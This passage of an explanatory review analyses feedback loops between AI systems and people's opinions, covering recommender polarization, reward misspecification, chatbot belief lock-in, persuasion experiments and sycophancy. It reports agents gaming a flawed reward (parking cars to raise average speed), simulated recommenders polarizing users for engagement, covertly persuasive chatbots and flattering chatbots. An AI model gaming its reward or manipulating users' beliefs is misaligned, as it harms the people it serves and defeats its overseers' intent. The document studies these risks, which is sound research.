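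Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content, which left it with little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the updated system showed these users more celebrity content. In their model, the recommender updates its policy only when a signal is large enough. The effect outlasted the campaign, as in hysteresis, but the lasting change may have been a better estimate of tastes that people already had.

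### A threshold in capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. In five cases, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those the decline was abrupt.

In one traffic case, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged the cars into the traffic, while agents with networks above a certain size parked them on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey time also rose because the parked cars never reached their destinations.

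An abrupt change like this can happen without feedback between a system and its users. Suppose merging earns a reward of 10, while parking earns 6 for a small network and gradually more as the network grows. The best available reward never jumps, but the agent's behaviour switches as soon as parking earns more than 10.

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which the optimizer's strategy changes. At a feedback-loop threshold, the set of stable outcomes changes while the strategy stays the same. Researchers can distinguish the two in a simulation. If they hold users' opinions constant and vary the system's capability, any jump that remains comes from the optimizer. If they hold the strategy constant and vary how strongly people respond, any jump comes from the loop.

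A change of strategy can also push a loop over its threshold. Suppose 0.6 of a shift in opinion would last from one week to the next without a feed, and a myopic feed restores another 0.2. A slightly larger model then finds a strategy that restores 0.5 instead of 0.2, by pushing users further towards the side they already favour. The gain jumps from 0.8 to 1.1, so recovery doesn't gradually slow beforehand, as it does before some tipping points.

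The best strategy can also change suddenly without the system becoming more capable. With the costs in the earlier formula and w at 0.95, influencing users becomes the best strategy when the gain passes about 0.85. The gain could gradually rise past that value because people have become more attentive to politics.

### Five capabilities, five parameters

"More capable" can mean several things, which affect different parts of the loop.

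| Capability | What it changes in the loop | Evidence that it raises the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | How closely the feed follows a user's leaning | In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the algorithms with exact knowledge of users degenerated fastest |
| Longer planning | The size and direction of deliberate pushes | Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation; none from deployed systems |
| Faster updating | How many trips round the loop fit into a week | Indirect: more frequent selection exposed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' game |
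| Wider reach | The share of people's information and of the training data that the system influences | Lee and Zrnic's theory |
| More persuasive content | How far one exposure moves an opinion | Persuasion experiments with chatbots, which measure the first effect but not what feeds back |

Better prediction raises the gain only if it makes the feed follow people's leanings more closely. The effect also depends on what the system predicts. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained on clicks learns the reactions first. Improving such a system could make the feed follow users' impulses more closely without bringing it closer to what they would choose on reflection.

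The effect of faster updating on the loop gain depends on how much of a shift each update restores. Suppose half of a shift would remain after a week without the feed, and each update restores a tenth of the shift. With weekly updates, the weekly gain is 0.6. With daily updates, about 0.906 of the shift survives each day, and adding 0.1 brings the daily gain just above 1. But if a daily update restores only a seventh as much as a weekly one, the weekly gain is about 0.56, close to the gain with weekly updates. Deployed systems are getting faster. For example, the system in *PIT* (2026), tested on Kuaishou, updates its index of items while it trains on a continuous stream of data. Nobody seems to have measured whether each update has a smaller effect when updates are more frequent.

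Data and people outside the system's influence provide damping, and wider reach leaves less of both. In the earlier example of Lee and Zrnic's formula, cutting the unresponsive share of the data from 40% to 20% would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.2, and retraining would no longer be guaranteed to settle. Pinterest has extended its longer-run rewards from the home feed to search, related images and notifications, so a similar objective now applies when a user leaves the feed to search. On Kwai in Brazil, generative retrieval supplies the candidates for 57% of what users see. Both are examples of wider reach, but neither comes with a measurement of its effect on the gain.

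### Why more skill might lower the gain

A good model of users can also show which recommendations would change them. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, without access to their preferences. They then used it to train a penalized long-horizon recommender. Its three scores summed to 15.52, nearly as high as the 16.05 of the version trained directly on the simulated users.

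The model was less reliable as a safety check. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for an unpenalized planner when the true figure was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized planner was only 2% off. It still ranked the two correctly, but its error was larger for the planner that a safety check most needs to detect, perhaps because that planner led users into states the training data seldom covered.

Readers' responses may also saturate. If they already see mostly content they like, a better recommender has little room to change the feed, and each additional article influences them less. The engagement gains of around 1% or less on large platforms are consistent with this. However, those gains were measured against older systems that were already strong, and engagement is a poor measure of influence. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans's planner polarized its users with about the same reward as the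 crude rule.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the objective may matter more than the optimizer's skill. In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, more capable agents did no worse by the true goal. In the video game, for example, one flawed reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and so also did better at the true goal of scoring points. Greater skill made results worse only where the flawed reward and the true goal diverged at high performance. The two were positively correlated in most of the nine cases, so a platform can't rule out the problem by checking that its engagement measure usually rises with user satisfaction.

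On this evidence, planning raises the gain if the objective rewards engagement, users become more engaging as they become more extreme, and the optimizer pushes users toward the side they are already on. The simulations show that an algorithm can find such a strategy under these conditions, but it is unknown whether real platforms meet them. If the objective penalized changing users' opinions, planning would probably lower the gain.

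### What a test on a weak system would have to measure

A near-zero average effect from a weak system is little evidence that a stronger one would be harmless, partly because the harm may be concentrated in a few users. Suppose a system shifts the opinions of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average shift is then 0.01 standard deviations, and a study would need about 310,000 people in two equal groups to detect it 80% of the time. If researchers could identify the susceptible users in advance, they would need only about 130 of them.

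The test would also have to last long enough for the system to learn from people's responses. Pinterest's first penalty for showing items that users quickly abandon improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were getting worse among less active users. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months, and a test of opinion change would need at least that long. It would also need surveys, because clicks can't show whether a user's preferences have changed or the system has found them. Lerman recommends measuring behaviour, preferences and values separately for this reason.

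To extrapolate, researchers would need to vary one capability at a time, such as the planning horizon or update interval, while holding the objective constant. At each level, they would measure every link in the loop, from opinions to choices to the feed and back to opinions. If all the links change smoothly, the trend gives a rough forecast of where the gain would pass 1.

As Pan and colleagues warn, such a trend can't predict a change of strategy. To predict one, researchers would have to look for strategies that the weak system hasn't found. They could write a polarizing strategy by hand, or train a much stronger optimizer on simulated users, and calculate how much reward the resulting strategy would earn under the platform's actual objective. If it earns clearly less than the current strategy, more skill alone shouldn't lead a system to adopt it. If it earns more, the weak system behaves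 well only because it hasn't discovered that strategy. The comparison depends on how accurately the simulated users represent real ones, and it covers only strategies that a person or an optimizer has already found.

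## Do conversations with chatbots form a loop with a threshold?

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among items people have made, a chatbot writes its own answers, and one language model may serve millions of people. Developers train these models on what people write and which answers they prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this creates a feedback loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to people who trust it, and then learns the reinforced beliefs. They predict that beliefs will become more alike and could settle on something false, and derive a threshold for when that happens.

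### Counting the same evidence twice

In their model, N agents estimate an unknown number. One is a language model and the other N − 1 are users. In each round, every agent makes a noisy measurement and combines all its measurements so far with the information it gets from other agents. Users get information only from the language model, which gets information from every user.

The weight λ₁ is how much the language model trusts each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the language model's belief. At a weight of 1, an agent considers another's belief as reliable as its own, while at 0.1 it counts that belief at a tenth of its stated confidence.

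All the agents also treat what they hear as independent evidence, which it isn't. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, a single measurement travels as follows:

1. The user who made the measurement counts it with a weight of 1. The language model learns this user's belief and counts the measurement with a weight of 0.1.
2. The language model passes its combined belief to all 100 users, and each of them adds the measurement with a weight of 0.01. To the user who made it, this looks like confirmation from an outside source.
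3. The language model learns from the users again. The measurement is now part of 100 beliefs with a weight of 0.01 each, which adds up to 1, and a tenth of that is 0.1.

The language model has now counted the same measurement twice, with the same weight both times, and it will count it again on every further trip. In general, each trip multiplies the weight by

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

which is the loop gain. In this example it is exactly 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the true value if the gain is at most 1, and on a false value if it is above 1. Like the threshold for retraining, this one depends on both how strongly people respond to the model and how strongly the model responds to people.

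Below the threshold, the repeated counts shrink and their sum is finite. At a gain of 0.9, the language model ends up counting every measurement ten times, so all of them have equal weight and the average still approaches the truth. Above the threshold, older measurements increasingly outweigh newer ones because they have been round the loop more often. If trust is 0.11 in each direction, the gain is 1.21, and a measurement outweighs an equally good one made 50 trips later by nearly 14,000 to 1. New evidence soon makes no difference, because it arrives at a constant rate while everyone's confidence grows exponentially.

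### How wrong, and for how long?

"False" here means not exactly right. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the permanent error is typically only about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the errors in the 101 agents' early measurements largely cancel out. The agents end up nearly right but far too confident. The error would be more serious if the early measurements were all off in the same direction, or if the true value later changed.

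Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but in their equations it lasts only while trust stays high enough. Suppose the gain is 1.21 for 100 trips and trust then falls to 0.09 in each direction, which lowers the gain to 0.81. The inflated confidence shrinks by 19% per trip and is gone after roughly 90 trips, and new evidence takes over. Recovery is slow, but the model has no second stable outcome below the threshold, so it has no hysteresis. Their extension to changing trust requires the gain to stay above 1 by a fixed margin indefinitely.

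Qiu and colleagues caution against concluding from the formula that any widely used chatbot is far past the threshold just because N is in the millions. Their reason is that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the language model gave its users a total weight of 1, however many there were, the gain would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the language model more than themselves.

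Fact-checking and capabilities that a model doesn't learn from people also work against lock-in. The equations leave out both, although they assume that users keep making their own measurements.

### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs expressed in words by simulating 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same language model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own opinions.

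On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started in two groups with an average near 0.5 and gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions help explain this result. They described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, and required a belief of fewer than ten words with an unambiguous stance. They also required anyone who consulted the authority to choose a belief already in circulation. In the voter model, copying existing opinions makes any finite population unanimous without a threshold or a language model. The simulation also provided no new evidence about the topics, so it couldn't test whether evidence would correct a false belief.

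Later work gives another reason for caution, because a simulated population that ends up at 0.9 may reflect the language model's habits more than feedback between people and AI. When agents don't hold firmly to their views, the DeGroot model predicts agreement near their average initial opinion. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), simulated populations agreed, but away from that average, because each language model misread opinions in a characteristic direction and the errors accumulated. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) proves that a small upward bias in each exchange is enough to make a population confident of a false claim from any starting point.

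Simulations also give conflicting results on whether such populations have tipping points. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a sharp bifurcation and hysteresis. With a Mistral model, the hysteresis was absent for plausible claims and largest for implausible ones, which were hard to establish but persisted once the agents agreed on them. In the *Bayesian Belief Layer* simulations, by contrast, raising the share of committed agents from 5% to 40% moved the majority's average opinion smoothly.

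### What changed when new versions came out

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's GPT models through a website over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely users' concepts spread over the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

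Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some specialized tasks from one model to the other, but note that this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest that diversity can rise as people discover new uses for a chatbot.

The evidence for the loop comes mainly from three dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. Qiu and colleagues call these changes sudden drops, but their test measures a change in slope, so the fall after each date could be gradual. Results on other measures were mostly similar, although one showed an upward change at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch. Among heavy users followed individually, later versions were associated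 with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Even without feedback, a change in the model could cause a clear drop at a release date. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse more requests or write in a different style, and users may then ask about a narrower range of subjects. To show a feedback loop, researchers would need evidence that the new version had absorbed beliefs from earlier users and passed them on. The WildChat analysis doesn't compare versions trained with and without recent user data. It also measures what people write about, and two users who mention the same concepts may hold opposite beliefs about them.

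Qiu and colleagues call the findings early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other things also change over time, and three switches are too few to average out such coincidences.

### One trip round the loop in a laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small loop in which they could observe each step. They asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

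A new group of people then did the task, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Before they started working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time. With the network, they chose it 56% of the time overall and 61% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer on each trial, so they had learned the bias rather than copied individual answers. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias didn't grow.

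A bias of 3 percentage points in the first group became 6 in the last, so the gain from one trip around the loop was roughly 2. But Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and don't know how long the learned bias lasts. If less than half of it survived until the next network was trained, the gain would be below 1. People in the first group also corrected themselves with practice, and their bias fell from 7 points in the first block to about 2 after that.

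Most of the amplification happened in the training step, where a bias of 3 points grew to 15. The amount of amplification depended on how noisy the training answers were. When the researchers used accurate answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they used random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. If a network can't find a pattern in the answers, its best guess is always the more common one.

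People can also become more accurate by learning from an algorithm. In a separate task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. Their own estimates became more accurate after they worked with an accurate algorithm and more biased after they worked with a biased one.

### AI between people

AI can also influence opinions by changing the messages people send one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed. For example, Google's gemma-3-12b-it made posts more favourable on every topic tested except atheism.

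To find out what such edits would do on a social network, they adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Opinions x lie between 0 and 1, and the AI turns an opinion x into

m·x + (1 − m)·ν

before others see it. Here ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the weight that the author's own opinion keeps. A person's new opinion is then

s·(innate opinion) + (1 − s)·(average edited opinion of contacts)

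where s is stubbornness. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions always settle at a single equilibrium, so there is no tipping point.

A small bias can nevertheless have a much larger effect in the long run. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average change from one round of editing multiplied by

(1 − s) / (1 − m(1 − s))

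The loop gain for a shift shared by everyone is m(1 − s). Suppose people's innate opinions average 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9, so one round of editing adds 0.03. The average opinion then rises by 0.06 if stubbornness is 0.3, and by 0.14 if it is 0.1. Without editing, the loop gain would be 1 − s, so the AI lowers it. The AI acts like an extra contact who never changes their mind, which damps other disturbances but pulls everyone towards ν.

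The researchers then simulated part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users, using editing rules estimated from the language model's real edits. The average opinion moved further as more users adopted the AI, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The average settled under these rules even when individual opinions didn't.

A platform can change the direction in which its chatbot pushes users' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the language model Grok. They tested the feature's instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the position of pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed an instruction to provide insights that challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

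### Persuasion is one factor of the gain

Experiments leave little doubt that chatbots can change opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, in conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

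AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers restricted AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, for one group, it covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which chance could easily explain. A broader three-question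 scale shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points and the broader scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. Even among people who received a persuasive conversation because of the covert instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

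The comparison favours open persuasion somewhat because the researchers measured its effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is a form of damping, and if it removed the same proportion of the effect each month, about 32% of a shift would remain after six months.

All these experiments measure how chatbots influence people. For a loop, the changed opinions must also influence the next chatbot. A rough calculation shows how much this second effect matters. Suppose that on a five-point scale a neutral chatbot is at 3 and a completely one-sided one is at 5, a lean of 2 points. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert arguments moved people by 0.05 points, or 2.5% of the lean, and the open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, or about 25%.

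If a developer trains a new model every six months, the gain is the 32% of a shift that remains on its own plus whatever the new model restores. The table compares three ways training could treat users' opinions. The fivefold exaggeration comes from the experiment with faces.

| What the new model does with users' average lean | Gain with covert arguments | Gain with one open conversation per user |
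|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Copies it | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Exaggerates it fivefold | 0.44 | 1.54 |

The figures come from different experiments and topics, so they aren't an estimate for any real chatbot. But they show that even very strong persuasion leaves the gain well below 1 if training merely copies people's opinions. To reach the threshold, the new model would have to amplify the lean by a factor of about 2.8 with one open conversation per user, or 27 with covert arguments.

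Users' reactions can also damp the loop. People whose chatbot argued covertly were more likely to consider it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But their trust in it and use of it during the experiment didn't measurably fall.

### The way back from users to the model

None of these studies measures how much changes in users' opinions affect a commercial chatbot. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and Qiu and colleagues point out that developers usually treat those preferences as if the model hadn't influenced them. But it is unclear how much any one belief in that data affects the finished model. For example, if people prefer a clear explanation of basic income, a model trained on that preference won't necessarily learn to support basic income. Qiu and colleagues don't know whether OpenAI trained on the WildChat conversations, and assume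 only that they resemble OpenAI users' conversations in general.

A model's lean could also feed back through public text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. If developers train later models on these posts, those models could pick up the lean even if it changed no one's mind. Qiu and colleagues' threshold doesn't cover this route, because all feedback in their equations passes through users' beliefs.

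A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also adapt to one user without retraining. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models this shorter loop. The gain is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user's belief and how much the user likes flattery. The damping is a natural return to a stable belief at rate r. When the gain exceeds 2r, the balanced state gives way to two self-sustaining beliefs in a pitchfork bifurcation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which a flattering chatbot could lead a user to false beliefs even if the user reasoned perfectly from the evidence.

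Models trained to please users could strengthen this loop. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an experimental study published in *Science* in 2026 found that flattering answers increase users' trust. In Qiu and colleagues' model, more trust means a higher λ₂ and a higher gain.

The available evidence on political opinions suggests otherwise. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on a chatbot instructed either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. When told to weaken views, the chatbot reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could strengthen them. If agreement from a chatbot doesn't make people more confident, the shorter loop has little to amplify. The effect could differ for personal beliefs, or for the few users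 who spend months with a chatbot that agrees with them.
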